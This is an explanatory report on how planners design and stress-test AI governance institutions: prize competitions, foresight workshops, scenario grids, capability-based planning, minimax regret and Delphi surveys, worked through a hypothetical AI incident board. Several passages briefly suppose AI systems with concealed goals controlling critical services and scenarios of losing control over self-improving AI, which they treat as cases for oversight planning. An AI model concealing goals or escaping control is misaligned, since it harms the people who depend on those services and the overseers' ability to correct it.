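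It is unclear when the foundation began. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes it as a hub "launched this year", but Ovadya was already using its name in a 2024 call for proposals from Metagov, a research group that studies self-governance on the internet. Joshua Tan, another member of the hackathon team, led Metagov. The call was for tools that help groups deliberate and that work with one another. Metagov's *Interoperable Deliberative Tools Grant Submission Form* offered $200,000 in grants, ten times the hackathon's total. The programme announced its decisions in July 2024, and its timetable had projects reporting back until January 2025. Some of the same people did this closely related work, but nothing connects the grants to the hackathon's plan.

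Other organizations have moved into the same field. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that participants had listed among existing institutions in the scan phase, launched Global Dialogues in February 2025 to gather views on AI from people in many countries. According to the organization's *Democracy and AI*, Global Dialogues has grown from a pilot into global infrastructure. A new coordinator would now have to explain what it adds to this work.

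The third winner soon renamed itself the Transformative Simulations Research Institute and shifted its emphasis to war games and role-play. No later public trace of it has surfaced, so it may have closed, changed its name again or carried on without a website. RAND, an established institution, has taken up similar work. Hackathon participants had named RAND as an organisation that struggled to adapt to AI, but its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that one of its centres has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI.

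The lack of later records for the remaining six does not show that their ideas were dropped, since participants could have continued them in new jobs under other names. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Xhope TAI Institution Design Hackathon* lists some participants' later employers, but this does not show whether they continued the work there. Villalobos, for instance, went to FLI, and Justin Bullock of the scenario team went to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

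Even a complete record of all nine proposals would be weak evidence of whether the prizes helped. Suppose three proposals had survived and two of those were prize winners. If prizes made no difference, at least two of the three winners would still be among the survivors about 23% of the time (in 19 of the 84 possible sets of three survivors). The judges were also trying to pick the most feasible proposals, so a better survival rate among winners might reflect good judging rather than the prize money.

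### A competition with 2,702 entries

The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Stockholm, had tried something similar on a much larger scale. It advertised a $5 million fund, 250 times the hackathon's grants, for the New Shape Prize. This competition sought better ways to govern global catastrophic risks (dangers that could harm most of humanity). It was open from November 2016 to September 2017 and drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries, according to Patel (2018), in *International Development PhD graduate seeks to remodel global cooperation*. Fourteen became finalists.

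The finalists met at a forum in Stockholm in May 2018. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists three winning entries. One proposed AI-supported global governance through bottom-up deliberation. A similar idea shared second place in San Francisco six years later. Another winner proposed a global partnership that would help the United Nations "to do itself out of a job", and the third proposed a set of new global institutions.

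At the forum, the foundation invited applications for working groups to refine the best ideas, according to Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation*, an account by one of the finalists. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff, who wrote the third winning entry, developed it into a long book that Cambridge University Press published in 2020. A book can influence governments for years, but it has no mandate, and publishing one is much easier than persuading states to sign a treaty.

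A prize like this is good at attracting ideas, and it drew entries from far more countries (122) than any workshop could bring into one room. But most entrants could not create what they proposed. New global institutions usually need the consent of governments, and governments had neither commissioned the entries nor promised to act on the winners, which more prize money would not have changed. The foundation might have learned more about feasibility by finding a few governments willing to consider a proposal and asking them to write the question.

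Judging the prize only by the number of new institutions would be unfair, since working groups and networks have some value too. An informative way to test whether competitions lead to institutions would be to compare the 3 winners with the other 11 finalists over the following decade. But the sample would be small, and the comparison would have the same problem of judges choosing the entries most likely to succeed.

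### Other results a workshop can have

Some workshops explore the future of AI governance without trying to found an institution. Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation, ran one at the 2021 Paris Peace Forum with SOIF, an organisation that specialises in foresight. SOIF's *Artefacts from the future* describes how experts from several fields and parts of the world discussed what AI might do for communities, organisations and governments, then wrote design briefs about the questions that seemed most important. Two designers turned the briefs overnight into four "artefacts from the future", objects that might exist in an imagined future.

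One workshop artefact was a handwritten street poster for a "Data Potluck", where neighbours would contribute their data to a common store as they might bring dishes to a shared meal. The participants then used the artefacts to discuss policy options. The poster raises questions that anyone writing rules for it would have to answer, such as who keeps the data after the potluck, whether neighbours can take their data back, and whether one neighbour's contribution reveals anything about people who stayed at home.

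A lawyer can show that an institutional prototype is flawed, for example because a draft clause doesn't cover a bank's logs, but nobody can show that an artefact such as a poster is mistaken. Artefacts are therefore more useful early on, before a team has settled on a problem, and would do little to improve the incident board's access clause. SOIF reports that the group wanted many kinds of participants in AI governance and approaches that went beyond Western values, but it names no policy or institution that followed.

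The Ashby Workshops, which the American non-profit Fathom held in 2026, came closer to designing institutions. Over three days, policymakers, technologists, business and religious leaders, labour advocates and security experts took part in discussions and exercises, including a simulated US–China negotiation. In the session on children's safety, participants designed an independent body to rate AI products for children. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), the body would be inclusive and apolitical and have access to companies' private data.

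The participants then criticized their own design, concluding that the most dangerous conversations children have with AI will be ones that no rating system was designed to cover and that regulators don't see in time.

An example with invented figures shows why this could be true. Suppose raters hold 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. They have about a 10% chance of seeing the advice even once. If children hold a million conversations with the chatbot every day, about ten of those conversations will include it. Testing ten times as much would raise the raters' chance to about 63%, but only for dangers that their test questions happen to provoke. A long, private conversation in which a lonely child gradually comes to depend on the chatbot would be much harder to reproduce.

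Ratings could still catch common and predictable faults, such as a toy that discusses sex with a six-year-old, and give parents a reason to choose a safer product. But a parent might read a good rating as a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The body's charter would need to define what a rating covers, and its label would need to make the limits clear to a parent in a shop.

Fathom's account describes the rating body in less detail than the one-page draft describes the incident board. It gives no budget or staff for the body and does not explain what would oblige companies to share their data. Fathom favours independent verification organisations as a way to build trust in AI, so it has a reason to present an independent rating body favourably. It published the participants' doubts anyway, which makes the account more useful than a list of the body's strengths. The hackathon's report does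 not pair any of its success metrics with a comparable statement of what the institution could not do.

The incident board could cover part of the gap. When a child came to harm, it could demand the conversation records, find out what had happened and report the pattern to the rating body, which would add it to its tests. This would come too late for the first child harmed, and it would depend on somebody reporting the harm, though a child who confides in a chatbot may have told nobody else.

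## How can scenarios test a proposed institution's mandate?

The incident board's draft charter assumes that there will be 12 serious incidents a year, that a national court can reach the developers, and that accident reports can take 12 months. The people who drafted and tested it had today's AI industry in mind. To see how the mandate would hold up under other conditions, planners can run a stress test, in which they check how the proposed design would fare in each of several scenarios.

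### From four futures to thirty-two

Planners often begin with a two-by-two grid. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual for British officials, recommends that at least 8 to 12 people list ten or more factors that matter a great deal and have uncertain outcomes. They describe each factor as an axis between two extreme outcomes and sort the axes into two independent groups, such as technology and society. They then cross one axis from each group to form a grid with a different future in each quadrant. The participants describe each future and give it a name that does not reveal whether they prefer it.

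For the incident board, one axis could be the number of companies that develop advanced AI, from a few to many. The other could be whether the major governments cooperate on AI accidents or hide the evidence from their rivals. Neither factor determines the other. Pairing the number of developers with the cost of building a model would be less useful, because low costs and many developers tend to go together, so two of the four quadrants would describe unlikely futures.

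Two axes leave out most of what could affect a regulator, but each added factor with two possible outcomes doubles the number of futures, so five factors give 32. In morphological analysis, planners shorten this list by comparing each outcome with every outcome of the other factors and striking out pairs that could not occur together. Striking out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. The list soon becomes manageable, but wrongly striking out a single pair can remove eight futures that planners should have considered.

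### Britain's five AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the office's second set of AI scenarios for British policymakers. To build the first set, in 2023, it consulted more than 70 experts and combined workshops with morphological analysis. Five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13. It published that set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023.

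The new set uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each runs from 1 to 5. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The right-hand column below applies each scenario to the incident board.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | A question about the board's mandate |
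|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, companies give AI little autonomy, and security measures contain most harms. | Will enough serious cases arrive to occupy 15 investigators? |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones, and misuse is widespread. | Who has the records when strangers can alter and run a model? |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, people still oversee most work, and allied countries share safety standards. | May the board exchange evidence with investigators abroad? |
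| Transformation Economy | AI is similarly capable, but it displaces many office workers, and most of the profits go overseas. | Can the board compel a company that has no staff in the country? |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems with concealed goals control critical services. | What use is a report that arrives after 12 months? |

The office wants departments to use the scenarios as a common baseline for stress tests and contingency plans. The scenarios are deliberately broad, so each policy team has to ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The office doesn't assign them probabilities, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another.

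It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add the policy they want to test. But the omission makes the scenarios less useful for planning a new institution. None of the five worlds contains the other AI regulators that Britain might have set up by 2030, so the test cannot show whether the board would duplicate their work.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges another gap in the scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI will also be more widely used. Restricted access or legal barriers could instead keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. The worst incidents might then happen inside the developers' own offices, with no bank or hospital to report them. A planner who wanted to test the board's power to open its own cases would have to write that scenario separately.

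### Running the test

*The Futures Toolkit* allows up to two hours for a stress test. Participants take one scenario, assume it has come true, and decide whether each design is robust, redundant or in need of modification. They may not change the scenario to suit a design they like. The facilitator enters the results in a table. A design that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs revision. If a design works only in some, planners can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan.

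Under Open Frontier, a group would probably mark the incident board "modify". If anonymous users have altered a free model and run it on rented computers, the cloud company may be the only organisation the board can find. The revised access clause doesn't make clear whether renting out a computer counts as supplying the system. Under Take-Off, a group might insist on the same-day warning power that the one-page draft lacked. The task of investigating incidents and publishing the findings would remain in all five scenarios.

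*The Futures Toolkit* calls a single workshop of this kind "rough and ready" and warns of groupthink and of participants defending their favourite options. In the table, "robust" means that a small group, after about an hour, expected the design to work.

### Testing what the text authorises

Planners can avoid some of this guesswork by asking what a document permits. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, grouped into five families of three steps each. In the family on representation, for example, a student first used AI for private help with lectures, then sent it to class as a disclosed proxy, and finally let it represent the student in an appeal.

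For each of the 75 university-scenario pairs, Poudyal checked whether the documents recognised the situation, gave someone authority to decide what to do, agreed with one another, set out a procedure, protected the people affected and provided for revision. A clear procedure could not make up for a missing decision-maker. The documents gave a usable answer in 16 of 25 cases when AI assisted a person, 4 of 25 when a person delegated a task to AI, and none of 25 when AI acted largely alone.

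The rules never contradicted each other outright. In 50 cases, the documents named a responsible role but gave too little guidance on how that person should decide. An incident board's charter could easily have the same fault. If the only rule is that "the chair opens a case," the chair has no criteria for choosing between a bank's $15 million loss and a near miss at a hospital.

Poudyal wrote the scenarios and did all the coding alone, using strict thresholds, so another researcher might count fewer failures. Staff at the universities may also improvise sensible answers that no document mentions. Still, the approach is useful for an untested institution because planners can check whether the draft charter covers a case before the board has a record, and without predicting how good the investigators will be. They cannot use it to learn whether a board with a complete charter would do the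 job well.

### Planning for capabilities

Planners can also start from the crises and ask what capabilities any government would need. Defence and disaster agencies call this capability-based planning. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply it to AI because they distrust the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the highest. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Isaak Mengesha had argued in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) that plans of this kind lead either to gridlock, when people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence.

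The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, it picked three questions with two possible answers each. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios per class, or 32 in all, though the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted a combination of answers, the team chose the most severe.

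A capability in this scheme pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities. Each assessment of a capability in a scenario starts with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?

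Raters then score each capability on two three-point scales. The effectiveness scale runs from no better than doing nothing to changing the course of the crisis. The externalities scale measures the harm that the government's own action causes, from lost money and effort alone to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk. Raters give their reasons before their scores, and they judge each capability from the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know it was needed and could use it.

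Planners could test the power to demand an AI agent's records against the scenario in which the payments agent sent a bank's $15 million to the wrong accounts. The power is applicable, and it is necessary if only the bank and the developer hold the logs. It isn't deployable, because no government can pass a statute overnight. It might score 2 for effectiveness, because the logs would help to recover the money, and 1 for externalities. These ratings are invented, but they give planners a reason to put the power into law before the first incident.

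Mengesha and colleagues rank the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one passes a chosen rule. They weight all scenarios equally and compare five rules.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it is |
|---|---|
| No-regret | applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | able to change the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
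| Do-no-harm | at least partly effective, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | at least partly effective and impossible to replace |
| Worst-case | load-bearing in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Two coordination capabilities, getting government institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under four of the five rules. If that holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk to accept. Under the fifth, the decisive-only rule, getting institutions to act counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a system already in use counted in 32%, more than any other capability. The agreement among the other four rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all set the same bar for effectiveness, and the decisive-only rule set a higher one.

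The team also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated, with no substitute for any of them. A country might therefore give its incident board excellent powers to receive reports and still be unable to act on them if no other body could shut a system down. This gives planners a reason to test the board's mandate together with those of related bodies. Britain already assesses 23 national response capabilities, but according to the paper, no body there is responsible for determining which of them an AI crisis would require.

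These results come from a small pilot. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of using an outside panel. One person rating all 65 in 28 scenarios would make 1,820 assessments, with up to five judgements in each. The team says it treats the rankings as tentative, and calls ratings of things no state has ever done "informed guesses". The scenarios also resemble Take-Off more than Slow Burn. The pilot shows that a few people can build such a matrix, but it provides too little evidence to decide which powers a new body should have.

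### Choosing between three boards

Planners also have to choose between whole designs. Suppose the government behind the incident board worries about accidents that cross borders and considers three designs. States could create a board by treaty, developers could fund a voluntary board, or several countries could form a network of national boards that share evidence. The planners score each design from 0 to 10 on how well it would establish the causes of incidents in each of the four futures in their grid. The scores are invented for this example.

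| Design | Governments cooperate, few developers | Governments compete, few developers | Governments compete, many developers | Governments cooperate, many developers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty board | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Voluntary board | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Network of national boards | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A design's regret in a given future is the best score any design gets there minus its own score. If governments compete and there are few developers, the voluntary board scores highest with 6, so the treaty board's regret is 6 − 1 = 5. Across the four futures, the regrets are 0, 5, 4 and 0 for the treaty board, 4, 0, 1 and 5 for the voluntary board, and 3, 1, 0 and 2 for the network. The minimax regret rule picks the design whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the network, which is the best design in only one future but never scores more than 3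 points below the best.

A planner who is willing to use probabilities may choose differently. If the future with cooperating governments and few developers has a probability of 0.7, and the other three have 0.1 each, the treaty board's expected score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 8) = 7.4. The voluntary board gets 4.9 and the network 5.9, so this planner would choose the treaty board. Both calculations are correct, but the one without probabilities protects planners against a bad mistake in any of the four futures, while the expected score relies on their being right about which future is likely.

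### Guessed scores and slanted scenarios

The scores behind this arithmetic are uncertain because nobody has seen any of the three boards at work. If another planner gave the network 4 instead of 6 in the future with cooperating governments and few developers, the network's largest regret would rise to 5 and all three designs would tie. Two sensible people could easily differ by those two points. Experiments would be needed to show whether working through scenarios improves such judgements.

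The choice of scenarios can bias the result even when every score is sound. If the planners had imagined only futures in which governments cooperate, the treaty board would have had no regret. Near-duplicate scenarios can also change which option ranks first. With equal weights, the network averages 5.75 over the four futures and the treaty board averages 5. Adding three more versions of the future with cooperating governments and few developers would put the treaty board ahead, by about 6.7 to 5.9. The largest regrets would stay the same, but near-duplicates can bias any method that averages scores or counts scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues do.

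After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios to guide US emergency planning. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that some state and local officials questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and whether too many were about terrorism. Federal officials replied that they had long experience of natural disasters and good data on them. They had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because they believed that existing plans or the chosen scenarios already covered what a flood would require.

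The slant did less damage than might be expected when 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism. Planners derived 36 capabilities from the scenarios, and GAO found that 30 of them, including search and rescue and emergency communications, would be useful in any kind of disaster. But all five capabilities for preventing emergencies concerned only terrorism. A lopsided set of scenarios may therefore do little harm to a mandate for general tasks, such as preserving evidence, but much more to a mandate for preventing particular dangers. If 12 of the incident board's 15 test cases were cyberattacks, the board would probably still learn how to secure logs, but it might never hire anyone who understands medical software.

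### The reply from robust decision-making

Researchers who practise robust decision-making (RDM), a method developed largely at RAND, accept that the scores and scenarios are uncertain. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail rather than succeed, and revise it to cope with them. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well across most futures to one that is ideal in a single forecast.

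Applied to the three boards, the method would help planners focus on what could change their choice. On the invented scores, the treaty board has a higher expected score than the network whenever the chance that governments cooperate is above 67%, and a lower one whenever that chance is below 57%, however many developers there are. If the network scored 4 instead of 6 in both cooperative futures, the range between these thresholds would fall to 44–50%. The thresholds depend heavily on the guesses, but under both sets of scores the choice depends mainly on whether governments cooperate. For this choice, planners can therefore set aside disagreements about the size of the future AI industry and find out which governments would sign a treaty.

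The reply is strongest where analysts have a tested model. In an early application to climate policy, analysts compared carbon taxes with and without subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 computer-generated futures. All of these futures matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projections of emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A proposed incident board has no record against which to test a model. However many times a computer varied the planners' scores, the results would not reveal a problem that none of the planners had thought of, such as developers who sue over every request for records.

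The planners could still use the result to decide what to build first. National boards can start work without a treaty, and the governments could agree in advance to revisit the question after a specific event, such as a second major power offering to share its accident records.

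## Do expert surveys and scenario exercises improve judgement?

The scores for the three boards were guesses, and so is the estimate of 12 serious incidents a year used to plan the national board's staffing. Planners without records usually turn to experts. But experts in a meeting often defer to the most senior or most talkative person, and most people dislike changing their minds in public. Planners can use a Delphi survey to draw on a group's knowledge while avoiding these problems.

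### A Delphi survey, round by round

Suppose the incident board's planners recruit seven panellists, including a hospital safety officer, an insurer and an engineer from an AI company. In the first round, each privately estimates how many incidents a year would meet the board's definition of "serious", and gives reasons. Their estimates are 4, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40 and 150.

A facilitator then sends everyone the median (12), the range and the reasons, without names. The panellist who answered 150 explains that hospitals use AI to read scans, and that a missed tumour could count as a serious injury under the draft definition. Several of the others had thought only of cars and chatbots. In the second round, the panellists revise their answers to 10, 12, 15, 30, 40, 60 and 120, which raises the median to 30. On the drafters' assumptions, 30 cases would need about 38 investigators instead of 15.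 Nobody has to agree with the median. The facilitator can run more rounds until the answers settle, and then reports the median and the remaining spread.

Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a former minister and the minister back down unnoticed. The feedback spreads information that only one person had. Using the median stops one extreme answer from dominating. The mean of the first-round answers was 35, almost three times the median, mainly because of the answer of 150.

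In this example, though, the person with the extreme answer knew something the others didn't. If the facilitator had sent round only the median, that panellist might have lowered their answer to 20 to fit in, and the group would have moved closer to agreement without learning what the panellist knew. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a section of a forecasting textbook, stresses that the experts never meet, so the facilitator has to pass on the important information and can greatly affect whether the survey succeeds.

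### What the experiments on Delphi found

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies comparing Delphi with other methods. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than a simple average of answers from people who never saw one another's views; in two they did worse, and two were ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group methods.

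The evidence that Delphi beats an ordinary meeting is weaker than the evidence that it beats averaging. If Delphi and averaging were equally good and each study were a coin toss, Delphi would do better in at least 12 of 14 untied studies only about 0.6% of the time. On the same assumptions, it would do better than an ordinary meeting in at least five of six studies about 11% of the time. These counts ignore the size of each study and of the improvement.

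Many laboratory studies used simplified versions of Delphi, with panellists and feedback unlike those in a real survey. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to tell which part of the procedure improves accuracy.

Harold Sackman, who had criticised Delphi from inside RAND, argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that its apparent consensus was really group suggestion, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that lay people's answers were mostly indistinguishable from experts'. Rowe and Wright's later count suggests that he was too pessimistic about accuracy, but even a well-run Delphi survey cannot get clear results from a vague question.

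Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they can check. After a year, the incident board's staff could compare the panel's caseload estimate with the real number. But nobody can check an opinion that a treaty board would work better than a network of national boards until at least one of them exists, and even then the comparison would be difficult.

### Rating institutions for AGI

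The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future through local groups around the world, put questions of this harder kind to a large panel. The study covered the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project defined as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people can. The study had three phases.

In the first phase, the team wrote 22 questions and collected the views of 55 experts and prominent figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. According to the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), some people gave interviews, others wrote answers to the questions they preferred, and the team took the remaining views from online statements. In planning slides, the Millennium Project (2023)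 put the number of interviews at about 25. The other 30 people contributed opinions they had already expressed elsewhere. Collecting views this way is reasonable for listing issues but not for measuring how many experts agree.

The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own answers. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. (It also says that 113 gave no answers, which would leave 225.)

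Participants rated possible requirements for governing AGI and then five global institutions or arrangements. This table shows how many rated each one's likely effectiveness as high or very high, and how many rated it as low or very low. The rest chose "50/50".

| Proposed arrangement | High or very high | Low or very low | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and non-profits, using narrow AI systems to carry out its rules | 90 (51%) | 35 | 179 |
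| A UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 85 (47%) | 45 | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 (45%) | 46 | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips held in a few internationally supervised centres | 75 (42%) | 64 | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 (41%) | 49 | 190 |

The study calculated its percentages by adding rounded figures, so a couple are slightly higher than the counts imply. The ranking is fragile, because the UN agency would have come first if eight of the people who rated it lower had rated it highly. The panel was almost equally favourable to a UN agency and to AGI that nobody owns, although these imply very different ideas about who should be in control. The supervised chip centres divided people most, with more low ratings than any other option.

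The winner is harder to interpret because its wording combines a multi-stakeholder body with the use of narrow AI for governance. One participant liked the use of AI but thought that setting up the body might be harder than solving the technical problems, and a single rating cannot record both opinions. Participants also had different reasons for their ratings. One gave 10 out of 10 to watching for signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make discussion of the idea more likely.

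Some highly rated requirements were aspirations that a regulator could hardly enforce. Sixty per cent of participants rated making AGI respect Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics 9 or 10. One participant pointed out that Asimov's stories repeatedly show how contradictory the laws are. Such comments are often more useful than the scores, because a planner can answer an objection or change the design to address it.

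For the third phase, five authors wrote scenarios reaching to 2035. Their titles, listed by Di Berardo (2026) in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, range from "Humanity Gets Lucky" to "Too Little, Too Late". One scenario describes a UN-led system, another decentralised models, and a third describes how institutions evolve and rights come to include AI. According to the planning slides, the scenarios were meant to test several governance models, but a stress test would place the same UN agency in all five futures. If a UN-led system succeeds in a scenario written about it, the reader cannot tell whether its design or the world around it caused the success.

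The phases also overlap in personnel. Ben Goertzel was one of the 55 people in the first phase. He headed SingularityNET, which the second-phase questionnaire used as its example of decentralised development, and the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists him among the five scenario authors. His expertise is relevant each time, but the three phases are not three separate confirmations of a finding.

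The Millennium Project (2026) released the combined study that August, and in October its deputy director, Ibon Zugasti, urged policymakers to consider a dedicated UN AGI agency. Fewer than half of the panel expected either version of a UN agency to be highly effective, so the ratings alone are weak support for creating one, though there may be good arguments for it.

### Agreeing on the problem

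The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, published a survey in July 2026 that did find a large majority. CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and members of a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 237 people addressed every section. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. The survey took about ten minutes and had no second round in which respondents could see one another's reasons.

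Respondents used sliders to estimate how concentrated advanced AI development would be in 2035 and how coherent governance would be, meaning how far countries would share common, enforced rules. More than 80% put coherence below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the median was 29. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI.

The respondents disagreed about who would build advanced AI. About 46% expected capabilities to stay with a few developers, while 54% expected them to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe an outcome that few of them expected. Older respondents were less likely to expect concentration, at 32% of those aged 65 or more against 61% of those aged 35 to 49. CFR gives figures for two age groups under 65, and about 57% of the respondents in those groups combined expected concentration. The overall majority expecting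 capabilities to spread therefore depends on the many older members who replied.

CFR summarised the results of its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", which claims slightly more than the slider measured. At the fragmented end of the slider, each major country has its own competing framework, but a respondent could expect this and still think that some of those frameworks would work well. CFR also wrote that more than 70% saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. But the questionnaire asked how much various events would shift respondents' estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70% thought that an accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. Neither figure measures how likely respondents thought the event was.

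Even if every respondent agreed that governance is failing, planners would still not know what to build. Of two respondents who put the slider at 20, one might blame rivalry between the United States and China and favour a narrow agreement between them, while the other might blame companies' influence over regulators and want a national inspectorate with its own money and legal powers. CFR asked who was most likely to set standards or drive a treaty, but did not ask people to compare institutional designs.

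Planners can still use the disagreement. Respondents are evenly divided over how many developers there will be, so the incident board's team has good reason to keep both the few-developer and many-developer futures in its stress test.

### Do scenarios make people better judges?

One purpose of scenario exercises is to reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this with business students in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). The students gave ranges for uncertain quantities, and their ranges generally became wider after they had worked through scenarios. This is an improvement if the original ranges were too narrow, as people's usually are. To find out whether they were, a researcher has to check how often the right answer falls inside them. For someone who claims to be 90% sure, it should do so nine times in ten.

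In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared management students who used scenario planning with others who used conventional strategy tools. The full scenario process reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss, and improved the quality of decisions on the study's measure. However, a student's business case is far simpler than founding a regulator, and the student doesn't face the consequences of the decision.

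In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can seriously distort experts' probability estimates. He asked specialists to judge the chances of various futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then had them work through detailed scenarios. Breaking a possibility into several vivid stories made it seem more likely. The experts raised their estimates for so many futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen. The effect was stronger among the more open-minded experts, who could imagine more ways for events to turn out.

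The same could easily happen to the incident board's planners. Asked for the chance that the board fails within five years, they might say 30%. Asked separately about failure through lawsuits, budget cuts, staff shortages and a hostile minister, they might say 15%, 15%, 10% and 15%. If each answer refers to the main cause of failure, the total is now 55%, although the planners have learned nothing new about the board. They may have remembered causes they had overlooked, or the details may have made each cause seem more likely than it is. A facilitator can at least list the possibilities together, including "the board survives", and make the numbers add up to 100%.

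These findings are compatible, because scenarios can widen someone's view of what might happen while also making particular stories seem more likely than they are. Planners can therefore rely on scenarios more for finding weaknesses in a design than for estimating how likely each weakness is.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), a later study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, examined transport experts rather than students as they evaluated infrastructure investments. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario they had just considered, and they came to prefer more flexible options. The preference for flexibility is encouraging for planners who want an adaptable mandate, but the effect of each scenario on the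 experts' opinions means that whoever picks the scenarios can influence the choice.

None of these experiments followed a public institution from a scenario workshop into operation. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of the literature on technology scenarios, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) screened 555 records from January 2015 to January 2025 and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what the people affected needed or valued. In ten, the aim was to anticipate threats. Participants could do little more than rank or comment on ideas in 21 papers, and they controlled the process in only five.

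Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and evaluated the scenarios, but not whether anyone later changed a product or a law because of them, or whether the threats they described appeared. So their review can't show how often researchers check these outcomes. The ten papers on threats would be a sensible place to start checking. One from 2019 explored the risks to children from internet-connected devices, and someone could now compare those risks with the problems families and regulators have since reported.

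### A panel with one member

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and some researchers now simulate them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play every expert in a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050.

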